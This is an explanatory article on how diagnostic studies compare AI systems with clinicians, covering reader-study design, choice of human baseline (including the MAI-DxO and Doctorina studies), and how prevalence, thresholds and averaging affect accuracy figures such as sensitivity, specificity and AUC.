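# Comparing AI systems with clinicians: accuracy, processing time and throughput in diagnostic studies

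## How AI systems and clinicians are compared

Diagnostic comparison studies measure how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system and a group of clinicians recognise disease in the same cases. The system may be an image classifier, which scores a scan or photograph for the presence of a disease, or a language model, which reads a written case or questions a patient and lists likely diagnoses. Researchers check both sets of answers against answers they treat as correct. They report how often each side was right, and some also report how long each side took. The clinicians, together with the information, tools and time the researchers allow them, are the study's human baseline.

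### The steps of a study

Researchers first collect cases, for instance a few hundred mammograms. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this for companies that submit devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is to include every consecutive suitable patient at several kinds of hospital over a fixed period. This is slow when the disease is rare. If 1 patient in 200 has it, a sample with 100 diseased patients needs about 20,000 patients in all. Researchers therefore often enrich the sample by adding diseased cases until these make up, say, a fifth of it. An enriched test set has a much higher prevalence (the share of cases that have the disease) than the clinic does.

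The cases should be new to the system. A model trained on images from the same patients, or even from the same hospital, tends to score better than it would elsewhere. Stricter studies therefore test the model on patients from other sites, which is called external validation.

The reference standard is the method that determines which answer counts as correct for each case. For a suspected tumour, it can be a tissue test. *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on statistics for device trials, explains that researchers also often use a panel of experts who are separate from the clinicians being tested. If the reference standard is wrong about a case, a correct answer from a clinician or an AI system is scored as a mistake.

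The clinicians then judge the cases. Radiologists and pathologists in this role are called readers, and a study in which several clinicians independently judge the same cases is called a reader study. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists the usual precautions. The readers should resemble the people who would interpret the test in practice, and they should not know which patients have the disease or how common it is in the sample. Each reader gets the cases in random order. If readers see a case twice, such as once with AI and once without, at least a month often passes between the two readings so that they do not remember the case.

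In the most complete design, every reader judges every case. Researchers can also divide the cases among readers. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, where they tested Doctorina, their own company's consultation software, on 150 simulated patients. Eight physicians gave 240 responses, so 60 cases had one physician's answer and 90 had two.

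Finally, the researchers run the system on the same cases and score both sides. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases and the physicians' in 57.0%, a gap of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.7 to 32.7). The interval accounts for chance in which cases were selected but not in which physicians took part. That could matter here because the gap between Doctorina and individual physicians, who each saw about 30 cases, ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. Petrick and colleagues describe methods for reader studies that account for both.

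Many reader studies are laboratory exercises in which the readers see an image and little else. In the clinic, they would often also have the patient's history, other scans and other test results. Petrick and colleagues explain that this design isolates the effect of the device and is not meant to measure the "absolute" performance of clinicians in the real world. Quoting the readers' score as the accuracy of clinicians in general therefore goes beyond what the design was intended to measure.

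### Measures from 100 cases

Suppose a radiologist judges 100 chest scans, 20 from patients with a tumour and 80 from patients without one, with these (invented) results:

| | Tumour present | Tumour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist calls positive | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Radiologist calls negative | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, here 72 of 80, also 90%. The prevalence is 20%. A patient who has just received a positive result needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are correct, here 18 of 26, or 69%.

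Sensitivity and specificity stay put when the prevalence changes, at least if the sick and the healthy patients are otherwise of the same kind as before. The PPV moves, as the formula that Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give makes plain:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

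An image classifier usually returns a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a specificity, and this pair is called the operating point. For example, a system might match the radiologist exactly at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, it might find 19 of the 20 tumours but clear only 60 of the 80 healthy patients, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%.

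Monaghan and colleagues use the real example of a prostate cancer test that divides the blood level of a prostate protein by the volume of the gland. In 2,162 men, a cut-off of 0.08 caught 98% of the clinically significant cancers and cleared 16% of the men without one. When only the cut-off was changed, to 0.15, the same test caught 72% and cleared 57%.

A comparison at a single threshold can unfairly favour either side, so researchers often also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) over all thresholds. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that a perfect test has an AUC of 1 and a test that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5. If there are no ties, the AUC also equals the proportion of pairs of one tumour scan and one healthy scan in which the tumour scan has the higher score.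 Pairing each of the 20 tumour scans with each of the 80 healthy ones makes 1,600 pairs, so if the tumour scan scores higher in 1,520 of them, the AUC is 0.95.

The AUC measures how well the system ranks cases. A hospital still has to choose one point on the ROC curve before it can act on the scores, and a clinician who answers only yes or no gives a single point.

### Diagnosis and screening

A doctor may order a scan to find out why a patient is coughing blood, whereas screening tests people who feel well. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the screening test to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of having the condition and are offered further investigation. In *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) puts the ratio at roughly one person examined for symptoms to thousands screened.

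A positive result is less likely to be correct when fewer people have the disease. Suppose the radiologist from the table, with the same sensitivity and specificity of 90%, worked in a screening programme in which 1% of people had a tumour. Among 10,000 people, the radiologist would find 90 of the 100 with tumours, but 990 of the 9,900 healthy people would also get a positive result. The PPV would drop from 69% to about 8%. WHO warns that false positives of this kind lead to unnecessary investigations and can strain diagnostic services that are already short of capacity. A test set in which a fifth of the cases have the disease does not directly show how large that strain would be in screening.

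WHO describes screening as a pathway that runs from finding and inviting eligible people, through the test, to referral, diagnosis, treatment and the reporting of outcomes. A screening programme works only if every part of the pathway works. Most reader studies reproduce only the reading of the scan, which is part of one step.

### AI alone, and clinicians with AI

Some studies compare an AI system with clinicians, while others compare clinicians' performance with and without the system's help. Petrick and colleagues call the device's own score standalone performance, and write that the FDA generally requires an assessment in users' hands when a clinician has to interpret the device's output. The reader studies used for this assessment typically have two arms, one with the device and one without. There are enough of these studies for a systematic review of cancer imaging alone, *Unassisted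 Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics* (Xue, Si and colleagues, 2023).

In the recent study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers gave every case a continuous score and a yes-or-no decision on recall, which means calling the person back for further examination. With AI, they read faster and their scores ranked cases modestly better, as measured by AUC, but the diagnostic accuracy of their decisions did not change significantly.

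An AI system outperforming clinicians is weak evidence that clinicians will do better when they use it. Nkansah and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a language model did well by itself, but physicians with access to it did not reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. A hospital that wants a system to give its doctors a second opinion therefore needs evidence on how doctors perform when they use it.

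### From image classifiers to simulated patients

In 1995 the FDA approved a semi-automated reader of cervical slides that used neural networks, according to Petrick and colleagues. The current comparisons with clinicians came with deep learning, which trains large neural networks directly on images. *Radiologists versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a 2017 study that tested a skin-cancer classifier against 21 board-certified dermatologists and found it on a par with them.

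Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, searched 31,587 records and kept 82 studies. Only 14 of these externally validated the system and tested it on the same sample as the professionals. The reviewers pooled the most accurate result from each of the 14. Pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for deep learning and 86.4% for the professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%, respectively.

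The reviewers called the AI systems and the professionals equivalent, but noted that poor reporting was widespread. "Equivalent" is a loose description, because the 95% confidence interval for the professionals' sensitivity ran from 79.9% to 91.0%, so the two could differ by several points in either direction. The average also covers very different systems. Among the 69 studies with enough data to calculate it, sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100%.

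Not all later reviews of single diseases find that AI systems and clinicians perform equally well. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* reviews studies of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In the four studies that included clinicians (13 in total), the clinicians had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 92%, compared with 93% and 89% for deep learning. The systems missed fewer tears but raised slightly more false alarms. Part of that difference may come from where developers set the systems' threshold for reporting a tear.

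Studies of language models introduced a test in which the system has to obtain the information itself. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), Google's model AMIE and 20 primary care physicians questioned actors who played patients in 149 scripted scenarios. Each script contains the diagnosis, which serves as the reference standard. The answer is a ranked list of possible diagnoses, so sensitivity and specificity for one disease do not fit this format well. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list is correct. AMIE was more accurate, but the consultations took place by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the physicians.

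Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, moved the comparison to live video, using 100 scenarios and 10 physicians. AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 91% of cases and the physicians in 77%. The right diagnosis was among the top three in 98% of cases for AMIE and 90% for the physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Conversations lasted about as long with AMIE (8.9 minutes) as with a physician (9.3 minutes), since patients need time to talk in either case. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), also gathers information step by step.

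In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent-care appointment, and their physicians filled in 60 surveys. In 16 of the surveys, the physician had not had a chance to look at the chat or its summary beforehand. In 75% of the other 44, the physician found the preparation helpful.

### Accuracy, speed and efficiency in one claim

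Accounts of this research tend to conflate accuracy and speed. The press release for the 2019 review, published on Medical Xpress as *First systematic review and meta-analysis suggests AI may be as effective* (2019), said deep learning had "enormous potential for improving the accuracy and speed of diagnosis". The review had pooled sensitivity and specificity, neither of which measures time. The claim can be extended to say that AI is as accurate as clinicians and far faster, and so makes screening more efficient.

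The claim that an AI system is as accurate as clinicians, faster and more efficient requires several separate measurements. "As accurate" refers to sensitivity and specificity at some operating point, or to the AUC, compared with a particular human baseline. "Faster" refers to processing time, which is the time a machine or person takes on one case, from a stated start to a stated end. "More efficient" is the vaguest term. It can mean less clinician time, which is the minutes clinicians spend on a case, including checking AI output and following up false alarms. It can also mean a shorter turnaround time, from the examination or request to a usable result, including waiting, or higher throughput, which is the number of cases a service completes per unit of time.

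## The human baseline: which clinicians, with what information and tools

When a study finds that an AI system is more accurate than clinicians, the result holds for the clinicians tested under that study's conditions. Researchers set this human baseline by choosing which clinicians take part and how many, what they see of each case, which tools they may use, how long they get, what incentive they have to try hard, and whether they answer alone or as part of a team. Changing any of these choices can change the study's conclusion, even if the AI system stays the same.

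### The parts of a baseline

Clinicians range from family doctors to professors of neuroradiology, so the result of a comparison with AI can depend on which ones it includes. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of models such as GPT-4, which gave the right diagnosis in 52.1% of cases on average. Physicians overall were 9.9 percentage points more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 points in the models' favour to 22.0 points in the physicians' favour, so the review found no clear difference. When physicians were separated by expertise, non-experts were about level with the models (0.6 points ahead), while experts were 15.8 points ahead (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1).

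A reader could cite this review as evidence that AI matches doctors or that it performs worse than they do, depending on which doctors the reader means. Its studies end in June 2024, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. The gap between experts and non-experts does not go out of date in the same way, because it describes physicians.

A study with few clinicians gives an imprecise estimate of how accurate clinicians are in general. Suppose that radiologists differ in their true accuracy with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of two randomly chosen radiologists then has a standard error of 5.7 points (8 divided by the square root of 2), even if both read thousands of cases, because extra cases only improve the estimate of those two radiologists' own accuracy. With 20 radiologists, the standard error is 1.8 points. The wide spread among the physicians in the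 Doctorina study suggests that real differences may well be larger, although part of that spread is chance.

Many reader studies leave out the patient's history, and participants may also lack the tools they use at work. These tools matter most when a task depends on recall. A physician who suspects a rare disease will normally look up its features before ordering a test, so a study without reference works is more like an exam than clinical practice.

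Participants' motivation gets less attention, perhaps because it is hard to measure. Their mistakes in a study harm no patients, so they may take less care than they would in practice. If 8 of 10 participants work carefully and get 90% of cases right while the other 2 hurry and get 50%, the group averages 82%. An AI system that scored 86% would be more accurate than the group average but less accurate than each careful participant. Participants who know they are being scored may instead take more care than they would at the end of a long shift, which would bias the comparison the other way.

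Diagnoses in hospitals often involve more than one clinician. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, so the relevant baseline there is the pair's decision.

### MAI-DxO and the hardest published cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows how much these choices matter, because its developers published results against more than one baseline. In the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into an interactive test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The journal selects such cases for their difficulty and teaching value.

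Each participant, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. On each turn, the participant can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model that the researchers call the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases only the requested findings. If a participant orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper generates a result consistent with the rest of the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available", which hinted that the participant was pursuing the wrong line of investigation.

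Another language model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged 8, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on 5, 4 of which it had graded too strictly.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures that has an existing language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests, and one checks the panel's output for errors. They debate and agree on the next step. Using OpenAI's o3, a low-cost version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy, and a version that runs several panels in parallel and combines their answers reached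 85.5%.

For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. The physicians used the same kind of text interface as the AI system, with no limit on time or on the number of tests. Their cases came from the 56 most recent, which the developers had not looked at while building the system. The researchers asked each physician to complete as many cases as possible, which might have rewarded speed over care. On average, each physician completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each.

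The physicians got 19.9% of cases right, and the best of them got 41%. That 41% is a slightly high estimate of what the best physician can do. If all 21 had a true accuracy of 20% and saw 36 cases each, chance alone would have raised the top score to about a third. Even so, the best physician's score was about half that of MAI-DxO. The main chart in the preprint compares the AI systems on all 304 cases with the physicians on 56, but this does not exaggerate the AI systems' advantage, because they tended to do better on the 56.

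Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside resource, for two reasons. The journal's cases are available online, so a physician with a search engine could have found the published answer. Search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to know what physicians could do by themselves. Both reasons are good, but the rule also kept the physicians from using their ordinary reference works.

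The models had no search engine either, but their training data could have included the cases. The researchers checked for this by testing on recent cases, most of which appeared after the training cutoff of the models in the preprint. This check may not hold for newer models, since the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include a case from 2024.

### What changed in the *Science* version

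A revised study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study gives scores for physicians with and without textbooks and online references, and adds a set of more typical emergency department cases.

| | Preprint, no references | *Science*, no references | *Science*, with references | *Science*, emergency cases |
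|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | 22% | 36% | 47% |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% to 85.5% | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Gap in points | 60 to 66 | 61 | 47 | 33 |
| Ratio | 4.0 to 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The AI system's score on the hard cases barely changed between the versions. If the physicians with and without references were otherwise alike, the references raised physicians' scores by 14 points, almost a quarter of the 61-point gap. Unless the researchers prevented it, some physicians could have found the published case, which would explain part of that gain and put the true gap between 47 and 61 points. MAI-DxO has a large lead over these physicians at either end of that range.

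The models changed as well. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's panel method adding to it. In the preprint, o3 already scored 78.6% without the panel, so most of the lead over the physicians came from the underlying model.

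The choice of baseline also affected news coverage. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) opens *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* by reporting that the tool is up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors. That is the ratio for physicians working from memory, rounded down. 박 gives the ratio for physicians with references later in the article.

The emergency cases are probably the better guide to everyday practice. Physicians scored low on the journal's hard cases partly because of how the journal chooses them, and they came much closer on more typical patients. The journal's cases also include no patients who turn out to be healthy or to have something harmless, so, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease that was not there.

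### One doctor or a hospital team

Patients with illnesses like those in the journal rarely depend on one generalist. A primary care physician who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the advanced tests. Nori and colleagues raise this point and ask, without answering, whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". The *Science* version also leaves the question open, since it again compared the system with individual physicians and included no specialist teams.

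A rough calculation gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose five physicians each solve 20% of hard cases, that they miss cases independently of one another, and that the group always recognises the right answer once somebody proposes it. At least one of them would then solve a case with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

so the team would score 67%. This is far too optimistic for five generalists, who will tend to miss the same rare diseases and will sometimes talk each other out of a correct idea. Five people from different specialties would overlap less, and each would be better than 20% on cases in their own field. Nobody has measured such a team on SDBench, so whether MAI-DxO would beat it is unknown.

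The comparison is also uneven because MAI-DxO simulates a panel, and its most accurate version in the preprint combines several panels, while each physician worked alone. This is reasonable if the question is what a hospital can get for its money, since running the model costs about 15 cents per case, according to the preprint, and assembling five consultants costs far more. To support a claim that AI is better at diagnosis than the medical profession, a study should compare it with panels of physicians.

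### Emergency patients on paper

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, *Science*, spring 2026) used a more routine set of patients. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several tasks, including giving a second opinion on 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model received text from each patient's electronic record as it stood at successive points in the visit, beginning with triage, when staff decide how urgent a case is. It found the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases at the early stage, according to *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

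The human baseline was two attending (fully qualified) physicians in internal medicine, who read the same text as the model. At triage, the better of the two scored 55%, or 42 of 76 patients, compared with 51 for the model. A comparison with two physicians can show that the model did better than them, and it gives some reason to expect the same with their colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about emergency physicians, who make early decisions from sparse information every day.

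The two physicians in the study could not see the patient and had only what other staff had recorded. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the researchers emphasized that the model used only text, whereas clinicians at work also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A doctor at the bedside, for example, can notice that someone is grey and sweating before anyone writes it down.

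The comparison was equal in the sense that the model and the physicians read the same text. The researchers made it equal by withholding information that doctors normally have and that this model could not have used in the same form. The result supports the claim that the model reads an emergency record better than these physicians do. It does not show whether the model would have beaten the doctors treating the patients, who had sources of information the model lacked.

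OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so it was an old model when the paper came out. The 67% is best taken as a lower estimate of how newer models would do with the same records. The human baseline remains weak whichever model it is compared with.

### Baselines from earlier studies

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers sometimes take the human score from another team's study. This also keeps the developers of the new system from handicapping the physicians, because the developers did not test them. However, the system and the physicians were not given the same test.

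In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Decision2Care with a physician baseline from an earlier study of a different system, MIRA. Decision2Care works through an emergency case by assigning probabilities to possible actions and diagnoses. It was right in 86.5% of 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. In the MIRA study, four board-certified physicians worked up 290 admissions and diagnosed 225 correctly (77.6%).

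The lead is 8.9 points, but the two figures cover different sets of diseases. The physicians' cases came from a benchmark of seven diseases, and Decision2Care was also tested on five others. The mix of diseases affects overall accuracy because some are much easier to recognise than others. Decision2Care was right in 99.9% of appendicitis cases and 45.7% of pneumonia cases, so it would score 72.8% on a test set with equal numbers of the two and 89.1% if 80% of the cases were appendicitis.

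Bao and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting. They left the physicians' result alone and recalculated their own system's accuracy for the physicians' mix of diseases:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \sum_d w_d \, a_d$$

Here $a_d$ is Decision2Care's accuracy for disease $d$, and $w_d$ is the share of the physicians' cases with that disease. The weighted accuracy was 84.6% (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 88.7), which reduces the lead to 7.0 points. The physicians' interval was 72.4% to 82.0%. Treating the two samples as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 13.4 points for the difference, so Decision2Care probably has an advantage, but its size is quite uncertain.

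Reweighting removes differences in the mix of diseases, but not differences within a disease, such as one sample having more mild or unusual cases of pneumonia. It also doesn't correct for differences in the instructions, the interface or how strictly the answers were scored. The borrowed figure comes from only four physicians, so it was imprecise even before reweighting.

These other effects are easy to underestimate. The emergency cases for MAI-DxO and Decision2Care both came from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. The patients in MIMIC-IV were treated at Beth Israel Deaconess, as were the emergency patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues. Physicians in the three studies thus scored 47%, 55% and 77.6% on emergency patients from a single hospital. The studies differed in their physicians, their selection of patients, the amount of information provided and the definition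 of a correct answer. If Bao and colleagues had borrowed the 47% as their baseline, their system's unadjusted lead would have been almost 40 points instead of 9. A borrowed baseline is useful as a rough check, but a small lead over one is weak evidence that a system outperforms physicians.

The same paper uses two other kinds of baseline. For drug treatment, Bao and colleagues compared the system's orders with the care the hospital documented on the first day. Reviewers judged that the system's orders followed guidelines more often than the documented care did. This baseline is realistic because the clinicians were treating real patients, but a clinician may have departed from a guideline for a good reason that was not recorded.

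One system was compared with three intensive care clinicians at predicting which patients would die. It did as well as the clinicians, although they had all the available records and it used only about half of them. The unequal information strengthens the result here because it put the system at a disadvantage.

### Performance and competence

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), uses a distinction from linguistics to think about such inequalities more generally. Competence is what a person or machine knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a low test score can reflect a lack of ability or an obstacle to showing it.

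Firestone writes mostly about image recognition, where part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from asking people and machines different questions. Critics had cited bizarre machine errors, such as labelling a patch of coloured static as an animal, as proof that machines do not see as people do. But the machine had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "static". In an experiment by Firestone and a colleague, people who had to guess which label the machine had chosen often guessed correctly.

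He recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on the humans, or give each side a version of the task that suits it and tests the same ability. Diagnostic studies mostly use the second approach, for example by giving both the clinicians and the AI system only a written description of the patient.

Physicians scored 22% on SDBench without reference books and 36% with them. Which score better reflects their competence depends on the ability being measured. If that ability is diagnosing patients, the lack of books hindered their performance, and 36% is closer to their competence. If it is medical knowledge held in memory, using books is cheating, and 22% is the right figure. Researchers have to state beforehand which ability they mean, because it can't be inferred from the scores.

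A plain prompt can understate what an AI model can do. Nori and colleagues found that their panel procedure raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points. The developers had 248 cases on which to refine this procedure before the final test, while the physicians worked in a chat window they had not used before. Giving the physicians a few practice cases would have narrowed that difference with little effort.

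*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) offers practical advice on concerns of this kind. The checklist is meant for evaluations of general-purpose AI models in any field, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues used it to review 115 human baselines, finding widespread shortcomings. It covers study design, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. Under the checklist, researchers should state which population the participants represent, how they were recruited and who was excluded. They should give humans and machines comparable test items, instructions and tools, keep the effort comparable, and report the uncertainty in both the human and machine results.

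The MAI-DxO preprint meets this standard fairly well. It reports the physicians' specialties, countries and experience, the rules on tools, the time they took and the number of cases they completed, so readers can tell that the result concerns generalists working without reference materials. However, meeting the checklist does not make these generalists the right comparison for rare diseases.

### Equal conditions and realistic conditions

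Researchers who want equal conditions argue that they make differences in accuracy easier to explain. Suppose a doctor examines patients and gets 90% of cases right, while an AI system reads summaries and gets 80%. The system may reason worse, or the summaries may have left out something important, and the results would not show which. Giving both the same information removes the second explanation. It also makes the study easier to repeat with the next model, because written cases stay the same, unlike conditions on a hospital ward. Equal conditions are clearly right for testing whether doctors or AI systems make better use of the same information.

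Equal rules can have unequal effects. A ban on textbooks handicaps a physician more than it does a language model trained on much of the medical literature, and presenting a patient as text does not handicap a text-only model at all. An advocate of equal conditions can reply that these differences are the model's advantage, and that a physician's years of training are also a kind of stored reading. That reply is fair if the claim is limited to the written cases. It does not help a hospital manager, whose doctors can consult textbooks and see patients in person.

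The argument for realistic conditions is that the manager's hospital is choosing between a new system and the care it gives now, so the baseline should be that care, including references, colleagues and referrals. A system that beats a doctor without these things may add nothing for a doctor who has them. A comparison under realistic conditions shows whether patients would get more correct diagnoses if the hospital used the system, but the result depends on the place. Nori and colleagues point out that their results may mean most for clinicians in remote or under-resourced settings. A generalist who works there without specialists to call on is in a fairly similar position to the physicians in their study, so 36% may be a realistic baseline for that clinic.

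Realistic tools for clinicians now also include AI. If a physician in the preprint had been allowed to ask o3 and had copied its answers, they would have scored around 79%, and MAI-DxO's lead would have been between 1 and 7 points instead of 60 or more. As more doctors use language models at work, a baseline of doctors without them represents fewer real clinics, and it becomes more useful to compare a new system with doctors who already have an older one.

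Running several baselines on the same cases avoids part of the disagreement. The *Science* version of the MAI-DxO study did this with and without references, and the 14-point difference is more informative than either score alone. A specialist team would be an obvious baseline to add. Microsoft also plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and physicians will evaluate them independently. If those physicians can examine the patients, they will have much of the information that the written cases left out.

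## What an accuracy figure measures

The score researchers choose can determine whether the AI system or the clinicians rank higher. Diagnostic errors are either missed disease or false alarms. A single accuracy figure combines the two, and the result depends on things that have little to do with skill, such as how many healthy patients are in the test set.

### Overall accuracy and prevalence

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a participant gets right. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

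$$\text{accuracy} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{specificity} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})$$

The radiologist from the earlier example has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. A colleague who is more reluctant to call a scan positive might have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

| Prevalence | Radiologist (90%, 90%) | Colleague (70%, 95%) | Calling every scan negative |
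|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 82.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 1% | 90% | 94.8% | 99% |

The radiologist is more accurate than the colleague when half the patients are ill, equally accurate when 20% are, and less accurate at the 1% typical of screening, although both read scans the same way throughout. At 1%, someone who called every scan negative without looking would be more accurate than either. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that putting every patient in the more common group gives higher accuracy the further the prevalence is from 50%, and they warn against judging a medical model by its accuracy.

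An AI system and clinicians can also have nearly equal accuracy but very different sensitivity. In *A Deep Learning Based Framework for Diagnosing Multiple Skin Diseases*, a neural network and 280 dermatologists sorted cases into eight classes of skin disease. Average accuracy was 92.75% for the network and 92.13% for the dermatologists. The network's sensitivity was much higher (83.5% versus 68.5%), and its specificity was slightly lower (94.1% versus 95.5%). Averaged across the eight classes, one case in eight has the disease being assessed and seven do not, so specificity counts seven times as much as sensitivity in the average accuracy. This weighting reproduces the published accuracy figures to within 0.03 percentage points.

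The imbalance is more extreme in screening. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compares an AI algorithm with radiologists' original readings in a population with fewer than two cancers per 1,000 examinations. At that prevalence, accuracy nearly equals specificity, which was 93.0% for the algorithm and 77.6% for the radiologists. The algorithm would therefore lead by about 15 points on accuracy, even though it found no more cancers than the radiologists did (67.1% and 69.9%, a difference well within chance).

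Balanced accuracy, the simple average of sensitivity and specificity, removes the effect of prevalence, but it still depends on the threshold each participant uses to call a case positive.

### Equal skill at different operating points

Radiologists draw that line in different places. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) found sensitivities from 69% to 87% among nine radiologists in India, who were generally less sensitive and more specific than those in the United States. The researchers suggest this is because tuberculosis is common in India, so flagging every doubtful X-ray would send an overwhelming number of people for testing. In the United States, the disease is rare and the aim is to prevent outbreaks, so a doubtful X-ray is worth following up. The radiologists' results still lay close to the AI system's ROC curve, as they would if the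 radiologists were about equally good at distinguishing X-rays with tuberculosis from those without it but used different thresholds.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that every scan gives a reader some impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from healthy scans follow a bell curve, and those from diseased scans follow another of the same width, shifted upwards by $d$ standard deviations. The shift $d$ is the reader's skill. The reader calls a scan positive if the impression exceeds a threshold, and moving the threshold changes sensitivity and specificity but leaves $d$ alone:

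$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity}) = d$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A reader with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a $d$ of 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.9. A reader with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity has the same $d$, as does a reader with about 83% on both (0.95 + 0.95). All three lie on one ROC curve with an AUC of 0.91, but their balanced accuracies are 77.5%, 77.5% and 83%.

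### The averaging error

Now let the first two be doctors and the third an AI system:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 95% | 60% |
| Reader B | 60% | 95% |
| Average of A and B | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| AI system | 83% | 83% |

The system is no better than either doctor at telling sick patients from healthy ones, yet it appears to beat their average by more than 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity. The ROC curve bulges towards the corner where both measures are 100%, so the average of the doctors' two points, which lies on the straight line between them, falls below the curve. A single reader who performed at that average point would have an AUC of 0.86.

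Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this error has biased much of the literature in favour of AI. They cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of the publications comparing humans with AI models reported such averages or figures derived from them. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, make the same criticism and add that the average would fall below the model's curve even if some human were slightly better than the model at every point on the curve.

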